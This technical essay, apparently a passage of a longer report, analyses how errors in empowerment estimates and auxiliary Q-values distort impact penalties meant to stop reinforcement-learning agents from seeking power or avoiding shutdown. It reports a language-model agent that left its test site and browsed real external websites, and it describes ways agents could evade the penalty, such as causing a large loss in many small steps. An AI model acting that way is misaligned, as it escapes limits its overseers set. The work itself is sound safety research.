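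In grid worlds of at most 400 states, Mohamed and Rezende compared their five-step empowerment estimates with exact values. The estimated and exact values peaked in the same places in three differently shaped environments. In a two-room environment, their correlation was 1.00 and R² was 0.90, which suggests that the estimates rose in step with the true values but were somewhat off in scale or level. An agent that only maximises empowerment can tolerate such an error, because it only has to identify the best state. When there is also a penalty, the size of the differences between states matters too, because the agent weighs each bit of empowerment against a loss of λ per unit of auxiliary reward.

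### A bonus that moves while the world does not

The decoder learns fastest where the agent spends most time and where outcomes are easy to tell apart, so the estimate falls short of true empowerment by different amounts in different states. A shortfall of the same size in every state would be harmless in an endless task.

Suppose the robot has the same four options in two rooms. In the familiar room, the decoder gives the correct action a probability of 0.95, so the estimate is 1.93 bits. In the new room, it gives 0.5, so the estimate is 1 bit. The bonus is therefore 0.93β per step higher in the familiar room, or 92β in total at γ = 0.99, which is nearly as much as a real gain of one bit. If the robot avoids the new room as a result, the decoder gets no training data from it and the error persists.

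If the robot does explore the new room, the estimate there gradually rises to 1.93 bits, even though the room stays the same. The values the robot learned from earlier rewards are then out of date. Because its bonus changes during learning, the robot does not face an ordinary Markov decision process, whereas it would with a precomputed bonus.

### The ceiling on contrastive estimates

Many recent methods use a contrastive estimate instead. A network scores how well an action and an outcome fit together, and has to pick the real pair out of K candidates, of which K−1 are mismatched. If the score is f, the estimate is

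log₂ K + average of log₂ [ e^f(real pair) / sum of e^f over all K pairs ]

The fraction in brackets is the real pair's share of the total, so it cannot exceed 1 and its logarithm cannot exceed 0. The estimate therefore cannot exceed log₂ K. With 256 candidates, the maximum is 8 bits, however much control the agent has. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the estimate's expected value is a lower bound on the true information, and noted that this bound must be loose when the true information exceeds log₂ K.

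The ceiling lowers estimates even before they reach it. Suppose each of an agent's options leads to a different outcome, the agent chooses them equally often, and the network scores every pair perfectly. Some of the 255 mismatched candidates will have the right outcome by chance, which lowers the real pair's share. Averaging over these coincidences gives the following estimates.

| True empowerment | Average contrastive estimate with 256 candidates |
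|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 6 bits | 5.8 bits |
| 8 bits | 7.2 bits |
| 10 bits | 7.8 bits |
| 12 bits | 7.9 bits |

At γ = 0.99, a lasting gain in empowerment from 10 bits to 12 should add 198β to the return, but it adds only 17β when the agent uses these estimates. Suppose the agent can make this move only now, and doing so raises attainable utility by 50, for a penalty of 49.5λ. With the estimates, λ = 0.35β is enough to prevent the move, whereas λ would have to exceed 4β if the agent used true empowerment.

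Like the cap on the bonus in the previous section, the ceiling limits how much reward the agent can gain by avoiding shutdown, but also how much it can lose by giving up options. Unlike with the cap, the designer may not know the ceiling is there. If an engineer later raises the number of candidates from 256 to 4,096 to improve training, the ceiling rises to 12 bits and the old balance no longer holds.

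Other estimates avoid this ceiling but are less stable. Poole and colleagues describe a family of bounds with a higher ceiling of log₂(K/α) bits, where K is the number of candidates and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With 256 candidates and α at 0.01, the ceiling is 14.6 bits. Lowering α raises the ceiling but makes the estimates vary more from sample to sample. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) modifies the contrastive method so that, with very many candidates, it behaves like bounds that have no such ceiling.

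One of those bounds, named after Donsker and Varadhan, takes the average score f of real pairs and subtracts the logarithm of the average of e^f over mismatched pairs. A few rare mismatched pairs with very high scores can dominate the average of e^f. If the sample misses them, that average comes out too low and the estimate too high. A sample estimate of the bound can therefore be above or below the true information.

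### A limit on every guaranteed bound

No cleverer formula removes the difficulty entirely. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that turns N samples into a number and guarantees, for every possible distribution, that the number is below the true information with probability at least 0.99. They proved that, when N is at least 50, the number will with probability at least 0.96 be no higher than

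2 ln N + 5

This limit is in nats, units of 1.44 bits. It is 23 bits for 256 samples, well above the contrastive ceiling, and 47 bits for a million. The limit therefore matters little in a maze, but it does matter for agents with very rich control. A robot that can set 100 light switches in any combination has 100 bits of empowerment, and a method would need about 90 trillion samples to guarantee a figure that high.

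They also prove a tighter limit of ln N, or 8 bits for 256 samples, on estimating the divergence of a known distribution p from an unknown one, q. The proof uses a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. Because the mixture includes some of p, the divergence of p from it is at most ln N. Yet in N draws from the mixture, there is at least a one-in-four chance that none came from p, and the sample then looks like one from q. A method that often gave estimates above ln N for q would therefore also do so too often for the mixture, whose true divergence is no higher than ln N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the information. Under the tighter limit, the number needed doubles with each extra guaranteed bit.

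For empowerment, N is the number of samples that start from the state being evaluated. In a large world an agent may visit a state only once, so its estimate there depends on how well a network generalises from similar states. Neither theorem guarantees that the network will generalise well.

These limits apply to guarantees, so an estimate without a guarantee may still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two uncertainties separately and subtracting one from the other. The result can be too high or too low, but in their tests on artificial data it was more accurate than the lower bounds. A designer can therefore choose an estimate that is almost never too high but may be far too low, or one that follows large values more closely but may exceed them.

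### Potential and effective empowerment

A perfect decoder with unlimited data can still report too little, because it measures the information in what the agent does, not in the best it could do. Researchers call the information conveyed by a particular way of acting effective empowerment. The maximum over all ways of acting is potential empowerment, which is the quantity in the combined reward. An estimate that is a true lower bound therefore satisfies

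estimate ≤ effective empowerment ≤ potential empowerment

The dead-end corridor from the first section shows the second gap. Of the agent's 3,125 five-step sequences, 1,558 leave it in the end cell where it started and only one takes it to the furthest cell. If it picks sequences at random, its actions convey 1.63 bits. To convey the full 2.58 bits, it has to choose the one sequence that reaches the furthest cell as often as the 1,558 combined. On open floor, random choice conveys 5.07 of the possible 5.93 bits.

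Effective empowerment rises as an agent becomes more skilled. Suppose an agent has one chance to enter a workshop where a competent user could make any of 16 products. Before it learns to use the tools, all its actions there have the same result, so access adds nothing to its effective empowerment. Once it can make all 16 products, access adds 4 bits, or 396β at γ = 0.99. A penalty of 198β for entering would therefore deter the agent only while it is unskilled. A designer who tests the penalty against the bonus early in training could wrongly conclude that the penalty is strong enough.

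### A method with two policies

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues use effective empowerment to approximate potential empowerment. They train one policy to carry out skills and another to move the agent to places where those skills have the most varied results.

In each episode, the second policy acts for the first 100 steps. The agent then carries out a randomly drawn skill for the rest of the episode. A contrastive classifier learns to identify the skill from the starting state and a later state, and the skill policy receives more reward when the classifier succeeds. The empowerment estimate for a state is the average value of eight random skills there, and the second policy receives this estimate as its reward. When the researchers trained the two policies in separate episodes, the agent no longer consistently reached useful positions in some tasks, because it had not learned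 skills from the places it moved to.

The experiments included Crafter, where the agents reached their 7 to 8 of 22 achievements after a billion steps. The other tasks used simulated robots:

- In one task, a four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball, and the researchers measured empowerment over all 42 features of the scene. The robot walked to the centre and stayed there.
- In another, they used the same arena but counted only the ball's position. The robot walked to the ball, and its skills kicked and dribbled it in different directions.
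- In the third, a gripper could push three cubes around. It moved behind the cubes, from where its skills knocked them different ways.

The researchers compared this method with their own versions of Mohamed and Rezende's method and of LatentGCE, the method in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*. With either one, the four-legged robot barely moved when every feature counted. When LatentGCE did get the robot to the ball, the robot kicked it into a corner, where empowerment should be low. The estimates from Mohamed and Rezende's method were unstable, and very large at the start of training, so a method built on a lower bound can still overestimate badly in practice.

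Ji and colleagues also warn that the sizes of the estimates cannot be compared across methods, because each method optimises a different objective. A designer who switches estimators would have to choose β and λ again.

The reward for skills compares 1,024 skills at a time, so it cannot exceed 10 bits. The researchers leave out the term that makes the reward a lower bound for the first 30 per cent of training, because it discourages exploration, and phase it in over the next 50 per cent. Because the reward's formula changes until 80 per cent of the way through training, a bit of estimated empowerment does not mean the same thing throughout. In Crafter, agents trained without the term reached more than 9 achievements, but their estimates were not lower bounds. Agents that had the term from the start reached far fewer achievements.

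### Information without useful control

Some changes to the method raised the estimate but made the behaviour worse. One was a more flexible classifier that could combine the starting and later states in any way. With all 42 features, it gave higher estimates than the standard method, but the robot explored less of the arena. When only the ball counted, the skills barely moved it, and the ball reached 280 of 576 cells instead of 539.

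A similar failure occurred when the researchers trained the classifier only on skills that began from a given state, as the definition of empowerment requires. With all 42 features, the classifier and the skills overfitted to tiny perturbations. The robot hardly moved, but each skill left a slightly different trace, and the classifier learned to identify the skill from it.

Belikov's example of a noisy channel explains how this can happen. Suppose the outcome is the agent's action plus some noise, both normally distributed, with standard deviations σ and ν. The information is then

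½ log₂(1 + σ²/ν²)

With σ at 1, this is 3.3 bits when ν is 0.1 and 10.0 bits when ν is 0.001. The information grows without limit as the noise approaches zero, even if the actions make no practical difference. Belikov notes that an agent could also increase the information by making its actions larger, unless the designer restricts their range.

The usual remedy is to add noise. Ji and colleagues added it to the states on which they trained the classifier, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the four-legged robot. By the formula above, movements with a standard deviation of 0.01 convey only 0.03 bits, while movements with a standard deviation of 1 convey 4.3 bits. But the noise level is another arbitrary choice, and halving it adds almost 1 bit for every independent quantity that the agent can finely control.

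An estimate can also be too high because it mistakes a predictable world for a controllable one. This can happen when a method builds its mismatched pairs by shuffling outcomes among all the states in a batch. As Belikov shows, the result is

I(s, a; s′) = I(s; s′) + I(a; s′ | s)

The first term is the information that the current state gives about the next one, while the second is the information in the actions. Suppose 64 robots are each locked in a different room and their actions do nothing. A robot's current room determines its later room, so if the batch contains the rooms equally often, the estimate is 6 bits, although the correct value is 0.

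In another of Belikov's examples, a dealer lays a random red or black card on the table at each step, and a robot waves left for red and right for black. A decoder can work out every wave from the stack, so the estimate can reach 10 bits after ten cards, although the robot had no influence on the stack. Subtracting what the robot's current observation explains brings the objective to zero here, but the objective is then no longer mutual information and can be negative in other cases. The original definition of empowerment avoids the problem by having the agent commit to its actions in advance.

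### Estimates from recorded data

An agent that acts in the world can correct some of these errors by collecting new experience, which an estimator that learns only from recordings cannot do. Garg and colleagues nevertheless obtained plausible estimates from recordings by training 50 skills together with a model of the future states each skill leads to. The choice among 50 skills can convey at most 5.6 bits.

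In a maze, the researchers' estimates were highest at the junctions and low in dead ends. In another maze, the estimates fell sharply at the entrances to teleporters, which send the agent to a random exit. For a robot playing football, the estimate rose as the robot approached the ball, dropped when it kicked the ball away and rose again when it caught up. For a robot arm, the estimate fell while the arm held a block in the air, because the gripper had to stay closed to keep control of the block. These patterns match how empowerment should behave, but the researchers could not calculate exact values for comparison.

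The four existing estimators that they adapted to recorded data did worse:

- One that learned its own set of skills reported its maximum of log₂ K bits almost everywhere, so a bonus based on it would hardly oppose the penalty.
- A contrastive estimator recovered the coarse pattern but was noisy.
- A second contrastive estimator, which used seven mismatched actions for each real one, also failed. With eight candidates, its ceiling was 3 bits.
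- An estimator based on the Donsker–Varadhan bound gave values with practically no upper limit.

Garg and colleagues also found that their own method can underestimate empowerment. The method includes a term that keeps the skills close to the behaviour in the recordings. In one dataset, the robot was nearly always dribbling when it was near the ball. When the researchers made the term ten times stronger, every skill dribbled there, and the estimate dropped at the ball, where it should have been highest. A bonus based on that estimate would have drawn the robot away from the object that gave it the most options. The method gave good estimates only when the term's strength was within a range of roughly a factor of ten.

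The amount of noise in the agent's actions mattered less than the theory suggests. In one maze, varying it from 0.0001 to 0.1 hardly changed the estimate. This may be because the model of future states has its own fixed spread, which prevents the estimate from counting very fine distinctions.

### Language-model agents

Text creates another problem because many sentences can describe the same state. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* converts observations into numerical representations that place similar descriptions close together, then estimates effective empowerment with a contrastive method. In text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, its estimates had rank correlations of between 0.80 and 0.94 with directly calculated values. When the wording varied, the typical error in the grid world was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for a method that counted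 each sentence as a separate state.

The final estimate is the difference between two contrastive scores. This difference is not a lower bound, and with a limited number of candidates, the errors in the two scores may not cancel. In a test where an agent had to find a password and log in, valid entries averaged 0.27 bits and invalid ones averaged −0.09. The estimates therefore distinguished useful actions from useless ones, but some were below zero, the lowest possible true value.

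The estimator failed more seriously in a customer-service test with models from 2024. In the retail tasks, the models completed only 3 to 7 per cent of their assignments. The smaller models invented many invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. As a result, the estimator gave them higher empowerment scores than the larger model. The commands did determine which messages appeared, but an agent with an empowerment bonus could learn to seek out error messages.

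In a web-browsing test, one model left the test site in 40 per cent of its runs and visited real external websites, which raised its estimated empowerment. This control was genuine, though irrelevant to the task.

### Which errors inflate the bonus and which shrink it

| Source of error | Effect on the bonus | Where the effect is largest |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate decoder | Shrinks it | Unfamiliar states |
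| Too few candidates in a contrastive estimate | Shrinks it | States with the most options |
| Unpractised or too few skills | Shrinks it | Situations the agent has not mastered |
| Skills tied too closely to recordings | Shrinks it | States where the recordings show only one behaviour |
| Very fine distinctions between outcomes | Inflates it | Continuous worlds with little noise |
| Mismatched pairs taken from other states | Inflates it | Worlds where the current state predicts the next |
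| Rare pairs missing from a Donsker–Varadhan estimate | Inflates it | States where the true average depends on a few extreme scores |

An error that shrinks the bonus usually makes the penalty relatively stronger, so the agent passes up gains that a correct bonus would justify. The exception is an underestimate that the agent can escape, like the one in the unfamiliar room, because moving to a state it has practised more then looks like a gain. An error that inflates the bonus raises the λ needed to prevent a move, and no value of λ is enough if the extra information is unrelated to the auxiliary reward functions.

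Even errors that average zero inflate the bonus once an agent acts on the estimates, because the agent moves to the states with the highest ones. Suppose ten states each have 3 bits of empowerment, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The highest estimate will average 3.77 bits, which is 0.77 bits above the true value. At γ = 0.99, this adds 76β to the apparent value of settling in that state.

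## What do errors in the auxiliary Q-values do to the balance?

Errors in the auxiliary Q-values usually favour doing nothing. The penalty takes an absolute value, so an error in either direction increases the penalty for a harmless action, while the penalty for doing nothing is always zero. Most estimates of empowerment are too low, so errors in the bonus often favour doing nothing as well. If the bonus and the penalty nearly balance, errors of a few per cent can determine what the agent does.

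### A charge for harmless actions

Suppose an action changes nothing, so its true auxiliary Q-value equals that of the no-op. The agent has only estimates of the two values, each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The difference between the estimates averages zero and has a standard deviation of √2·σ. But the penalty depends on the size of the difference, which averages

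√2·σ · √(2/π) = 1.13σ

The agent therefore receives an average penalty of 1.13λσ for an action that should have no penalty. A gain-only penalty applies only when the error looks like a gain, so its average is half as large, 0.56λσ. Under a signed penalty, the errors would average out.

The excess shrinks quickly when an action does cause a real change:

| True gain in attainable utility | Average measured change, absolute | Average measured change, gain-only |
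|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13σ | 0.56σ |
| σ | 1.40σ | 1.20σ |
| 2σ | 2.10σ | 2.05σ |
| 4σ | 4.00σ | 4.00σ |

If σ is 1, the penalty for breaking a vase worth 99 is about right on average. But at γ = 0.99, an agent that makes a harmless move at every step accumulates a total penalty of 113λ, which is more than the penalty for breaking the vase. The agent can avoid this total penalty by standing still, because the penalty then compares the no-op with itself.

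Adding auxiliary reward functions makes the penalty more uniform but does not lower its average, since each function contributes the same 1.13σ. With one function, the measured change varies between harmless actions with a standard deviation of 0.85σ. With 30 functions whose errors are independent, the standard deviation falls to 0.16σ, so the agent incurs a nearly fixed penalty whenever it acts.

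An agent that can choose among harmless moves avoids part of the penalty caused by estimation errors by picking the move with the smallest measured change. With one auxiliary function and four such moves, that change averages about 0.4σ. With eight functions it is about twice as large, because averaging across functions makes very small measured changes less likely. When every option is harmful, picking the smallest measured change understates the harm. If σ is 1 and an agent has ten routes that each reduce attainable utility by 10, the smallest measured change averages about 8.5.

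If the errors for the action and the no-op have correlation ρ, the average penalty for a harmless action is 1.13λσ·√(1−ρ). At a correlation of 0.9 it falls to 0.36λσ, and at 1 it disappears. If a network overrates every action in a room by 20, the errors cancel. An error in the no-op's value alone is worse, because it affects every comparison. If the network underrates doing nothing by 2, every harmless action in that state appears to raise the auxiliary value by 2. This could easily happen, because an agent practising an auxiliary goal has little reason to stand still and so collects little data on the no-op.

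### Overestimated Q-values

The errors so far average zero, but Q-learning tends to produce estimates that are too high. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q_i(s,a) towards the target

R_i + γ_aux · max over a′ of Q_i(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state. The maximum tends to pick out an action whose value the agent has overestimated. If four actions are each worth 50 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 51.03. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) traces the problem to the use of a single table both to select the best action and to evaluate it.

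The excess then spreads to earlier states through their targets. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives separate upper bounds for overestimates and underestimates of the true values. The maximum can amplify overestimates, and the bound on underestimates is tighter. Lee cautions that this is a difference between upper bounds, so an individual training run may not show it.

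The excess differs between states, so it doesn't fully cancel when the agent compares an action with the no-op. In tests with artificial noise, *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) found that the excess grew with the noise and was larger when the available actions had similar values. *ADDQ* (2025) proves that in a simple task with k actions and n episodes, the average excess is at least of the order of σ√(k·log k)/√n. Going from 4 actions to 16 nearly triples this bound, and quadrupling the number of episodes halves it.

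States with many equally good actions often have high empowerment, so the penalty can be most exaggerated for the moves that the bonus encourages. Suppose an auxiliary reward function gives 0.5 per step on both sides of a door that is about to lock. Once the door has locked, the near side offers only one action, while the far side offers four equally good ones. If the learner keeps making fresh errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, each target on the far side is too high by about 0.1, and at γ_aux = 0.99 the excess builds up to about 10. Walking through the door therefore carries a penalty of about 10λ, even though it doesn't change the auxiliary reward available.

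The usual remedy is double Q-learning, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* dates to 2010. It keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to choose the best action and the other to evaluate it. It does not always remove the bias completely. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) tested it on a textbook example in which random exploration alone makes the agent choose the worse action 5 per cent of the time. After training had converged, the agent still chose that action slightly more than 5 per cent of the time.

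### Discounts close to 1

A high γ_aux makes the penalty respond strongly to lasting changes but makes small changes hard to measure. As γ_aux approaches 1, attainable utilities keep growing but the effect of an ordinary step does not, so an error that is small relative to the whole value can be larger than that effect. The table assumes an error of 1 per cent of the highest possible value.

| γ_aux | Highest attainable utility | 1% error | Average charge for a harmless action | Charge for an ordinary step without errors |
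|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.11λ | 0.90λ |
| 0.97 | 33 | 0.33 | 0.38λ | 0.97λ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 1.1λ | 0.99λ |
| 0.996 | 250 | 2.5 | 2.8λ | 1.00λ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 11λ | 1.00λ |

Dividing the penalty by the no-op's value would shrink the last two columns equally, so it would not help.

This fits the 2019 result that agents did worse at discounts above 0.996, even though Turner and colleagues gave them 6,000 episodes in worlds with only dozens of states. In the much larger SafeLife levels, they used a discount of 0.97, which gives an effective horizon of 33 steps, although episodes typically lasted hundreds.

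### How the SafeLife agent learned its penalty

In 2020, Turner and colleagues trained an agent in SafeLife in stages. The agent first took 100,000 random steps, and they used recordings of what it saw to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each screen into a short code and tries to reconstruct the screen from it. The code was a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this reward. They then froze the Q-network, and the agent spent the remaining 3.9 million steps learning its task with the penalty. The preparation raised the computing time per trial from 6 GPU-hours to 8.

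The structure of the auxiliary reward affected how well the penalty prevented side effects. Turner and his co-authors tried replacing the autoencoder with a random weighted sum of the pixels, and on two of the easier tasks the agent then did little better on side effects than one with no penalty. But on the task with the most unpredictable surroundings, the random version still removed 48 per cent of the side effects.

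*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* also describes the Q-network as measuring on-policy value, the reward that the partly trained auxiliary policy would collect, rather than optimal value. This makes the estimate of attainable utility too low, especially where the policy has learned little. If the policy never learned to use a tool, the penalty does not account for the agent gaining or losing access to it.

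Freezing the auxiliary Q-values gives the agent a fixed penalty to learn from, but also keeps their errors from being corrected. A reviewer of the SafeLife paper by Turner and colleagues asked whether longer training would lead the agent to exploit the single auxiliary function and cause more damage. When training continued from 5 million to 15 million steps, with three runs per task, side effects fell by 12 to 53 per cent on three tasks and rose by 17 per cent on the fourth, which had unpredictable surroundings.

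Those agents had no empowerment bonus. A bonus would draw the agent towards tools and places that it rarely reached in the first 1.1 million steps, where the frozen network has to extrapolate. If σ is 0.5 in familiar rooms and 5 in a new workshop, every harmless action in the workshop carries an average penalty of 5.6λ instead of 0.56λ, and more experience will not reduce it. Alternatively, the network may give almost the same value to every unfamiliar action. The agent can then break or take things in the workshop with almost no penalty. A designer who adds a bonus would therefore need to check the frozen Q-values in the places the bonus leads to.

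### Why did more auxiliary functions make things worse?

Turner and colleagues expected extra auxiliary reward functions to help in SafeLife because they had helped in the 2019 grid worlds. They tried one, two, four and eight functions, with 15 training runs for each setting. They were surprised that the agent did well with one and poorly with more than two. The 2022 thesis still lists this result as unexplained.

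Their description of the method suggests part of an answer. For these tests they kept the autoencoder's code at a single number and used that number as each auxiliary reward, at most multiplying it by a random positive constant. Reward functions that differ only by a positive factor have the same optimal policy. If the auxiliary rewards differed only in this way, the agents with eight functions had eight separately trained Q-networks but only one goal to protect.

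That would explain why extra functions did not help. They may have done harm because errors average out across more networks, so fewer actions have a low penalty by chance and the agent receives closer to the full penalty for every action. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. Chance may also have contributed, because results varied widely between sets of levels. Turner and colleagues listed this variation among their open questions.

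In a related test, Turner and colleagues lengthened the autoencoder's code, which made the auxiliary rewards more varied. With most numbers of levels, a longer code went with more side effects. The agent also learned these rewards less well, so its Q-values were presumably worse. One reviewer of the paper objected that the experiment therefore could not separate the effects of richer auxiliary goals from those of bad estimates.

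The later evidence is weak. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Navigation Environments*, a set of undated slides from a student project, Saxena and Crowley report on SafeLife levels where an agent has to reach a goal without disturbing green cells. They trained one network on both the task and auxiliary rewards, with shared early layers. The lowest side-effect score was 2.9 with one auxiliary function, 2.8 with two, and 2 with four or eight, compared with lowest scores of 5.2 for an ordinary agent and 3 for an agent with the standard penalty.

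These are the best scores reached, not averages. The method does not need a no-op action and does not appear to subtract any penalty from the reward. The auxiliary rewards may simply have helped the shared layers learn useful features, so the results do not show that a penalty works well with eight functions.

### When the bonus and the penalty nearly balance

Errors matter most when the agent subtracts one large quantity from another of similar size. Suppose entering a workshop adds 10 to the return through the bonus and subtracts 9.5 through the penalty. The true advantage is 0.5, so the agent should enter. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error of 5 per cent, the errors have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.475, and their difference has a standard deviation of

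√(0.5² + 0.475²) = 0.69

The true advantage is only 0.72 standard deviations above zero, so the agent gets the sign wrong about 23 per cent of the time. The risk depends strongly on how close the two terms are:

| Bonus | Penalty | Chance of the wrong sign with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 44% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 23% |
| 10 | 9 | 7% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.1% |

A wrong decision lowers the combined reward by only 0.5. But the designer may care much more than this suggests about whether the agent enters the workshop, because the weights only roughly reflect what the designer wants. The agent's behaviour is least predictable when the designer tunes λ so that the agent barely stays out.

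Repeated decisions make this worse if the agent makes fresh errors each time. Suppose the figures are reversed, so that the agent should stay out of the workshop, and the door locks behind it if it enters. With fresh errors, the chance that it has entered after ten decisions is 93 per cent. With frozen estimates it makes the same error every time, so the chance stays at 23 per cent.

Consistent errors can also reverse the sign, and more data of the same kind will not reveal them. If the bonus is 2.6 per cent too low and the penalty 2.6 per cent too high, the advantage of 0.5 disappears. With λ at 1 and errors of 0.05 in each auxiliary Q-value, each harmless step on the way to the workshop reduces the reward by 0.056 on average. Over ten such steps, the reduction exceeds the whole advantage, even if the agent judges the workshop itself perfectly.

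### Learning everything at once

If an agent learns its policy, its decoder and its auxiliary Q-values together, each affects the data that the others learn from. Suppose the agent finds the workshop by chance. The bonus is too low at first, as in any unfamiliar room, and noisy auxiliary Q-values add a large penalty to harmless actions. So the agent leaves and stops collecting the data that would correct both errors. In the extreme case, it does nothing anywhere and never learns about any action except doing nothing.

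If the agent stays long enough to learn the tools, its estimated empowerment rises, and so do its auxiliary Q-values. But the Q-values rise about equally for acting and for idling, because the agent could still use the tools after one idle step. The penalty compares these two values at the same moment, so it does not apply to ability gained by learning. The agent may enter with almost no penalty, while its Q-values reflect nothing of value inside, and then collect a growing bonus. Under an absolute penalty, it would also be penalized heavily for leaving, because by then its Q-values would reflect what it would lose.

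In 2019, Turner and colleagues had an agent learn its auxiliary Q-values and its policy together. The agent acted at random for the first 4,000 episodes and took a random action 20 per cent of the time for the last 2,000, so it kept collecting data about actions that the penalty discouraged.

They also proved that the penalty, and then the agent's own Q-values, converge to the correct values. The proof assumes a table of values, an agent that never stops exploring and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable speed. The error in the penalty is at most the sum of the errors in the two Q-values. To bring the agent's own Q-values within ε of their correct values, the proof first requires the combined reward to be within ε(1−γ)/2 of its correct value. At γ = 0.996, Q-values accurate to 0.1 therefore require rewards accurate to 0.0002. The same argument would cover an empowerment bonus if its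 estimates also converged, but estimates from a neural-network decoder are not guaranteed to converge.

### What could reduce the errors

Freezing the network is the only remedy that has been tested directly with an attainable-utility penalty in a large world, SafeLife. A designer could also unfreeze the network periodically, retrain it on the states that the bonus has led to and freeze it again. Turner and colleagues suggested training the auxiliary values and the policy simultaneously, using off-policy learning, in which an agent learns about one goal from data it collected while pursuing another. Neither idea appears to have been tried with both the bonus and the penalty in the reward.

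Slower updates are common in work on empowerment alone. For their robots, Ji and colleagues calculated learning targets from a copy of the value network that moved 2 per cent of the way towards the current version at each update, so closing half of any gap took 34 updates. They trained the skill classifier only on recent episodes, because it has to describe the current skills, but the value networks could use much older data. True auxiliary Q-values don't depend on the agent's current policy, so the agent could learn them from old data too. Ji and colleagues did not report separate tests of these choices, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

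Averaging the Q-values from an ensemble of ten separately trained networks would cut the penalty for a harmless action from 1.13λσ to 0.36λσ if the networks' errors were independent. The agent has to average the Q-values before it takes the absolute value of the change, since averaging ten absolute changes would leave the penalty at 1.13λσ. Networks trained on the same data also share some errors, which averaging cannot remove.

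*REValueD* (2024) tested an ensemble on the task values of simulated robots. The average score rose from 605 to 833 for a humanoid learning to stand, from 417 to 478 for one learning to run, and from 641 to 820 for a walking dog. These results are good evidence that ensembles help with ordinary Q-values, but nobody appears to have tested one for the penalty.

A dead zone replaces |ΔQ_i| with max(|ΔQ_i| − c, 0), so small measured changes add nothing to the penalty. With c at 3σ, the average penalty for a harmless action falls from 1.13λσ to 0.02λσ. If σ is 1, the penalty for the door about to lock falls only from 49.5λ to about 46.5λ. The designer should apply the dead zone to each auxiliary function before averaging. If the designer applies it after averaging, a broken vase that matters to only one of 30 functions changes the average by 3.3 and incurs almost no penalty.

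However, an agent could cause a large loss in fifty steps of 2 each and incur almost no penalty. It is also unclear what c should be in unfamiliar places. A larger c there would keep the noise from discouraging exploration, but it would also give the agent the most freedom where its estimates are worst. No one appears to have published a test of a dead zone in this penalty.

Shared estimates would reduce the noise in the comparison. Turner and colleagues suggested that an agent could learn the difference Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,no-op) directly, without first learning the two large values. For an ordinary step, the agent would then estimate a number no larger than 1 at any discount. In the closest test, Saxena and Crowley trained a network to predict the final penalty, and most episodes ran out of time before the agent reached the goal. The network did not predict the signed difference, so the suggestion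 remains untested.

The bonus and the penalty could also share a network, which would tend to make both too high or both too low in the same states. In the workshop example, a correlation of 0.8 between the two errors would lower the chance of a wrong sign from 23 to 5 per cent, while a correlation of −0.8 would raise it to 29 per cent. With today's usual methods, the errors may well be in opposite directions, with the bonus too low and the auxiliary Q-values too high.
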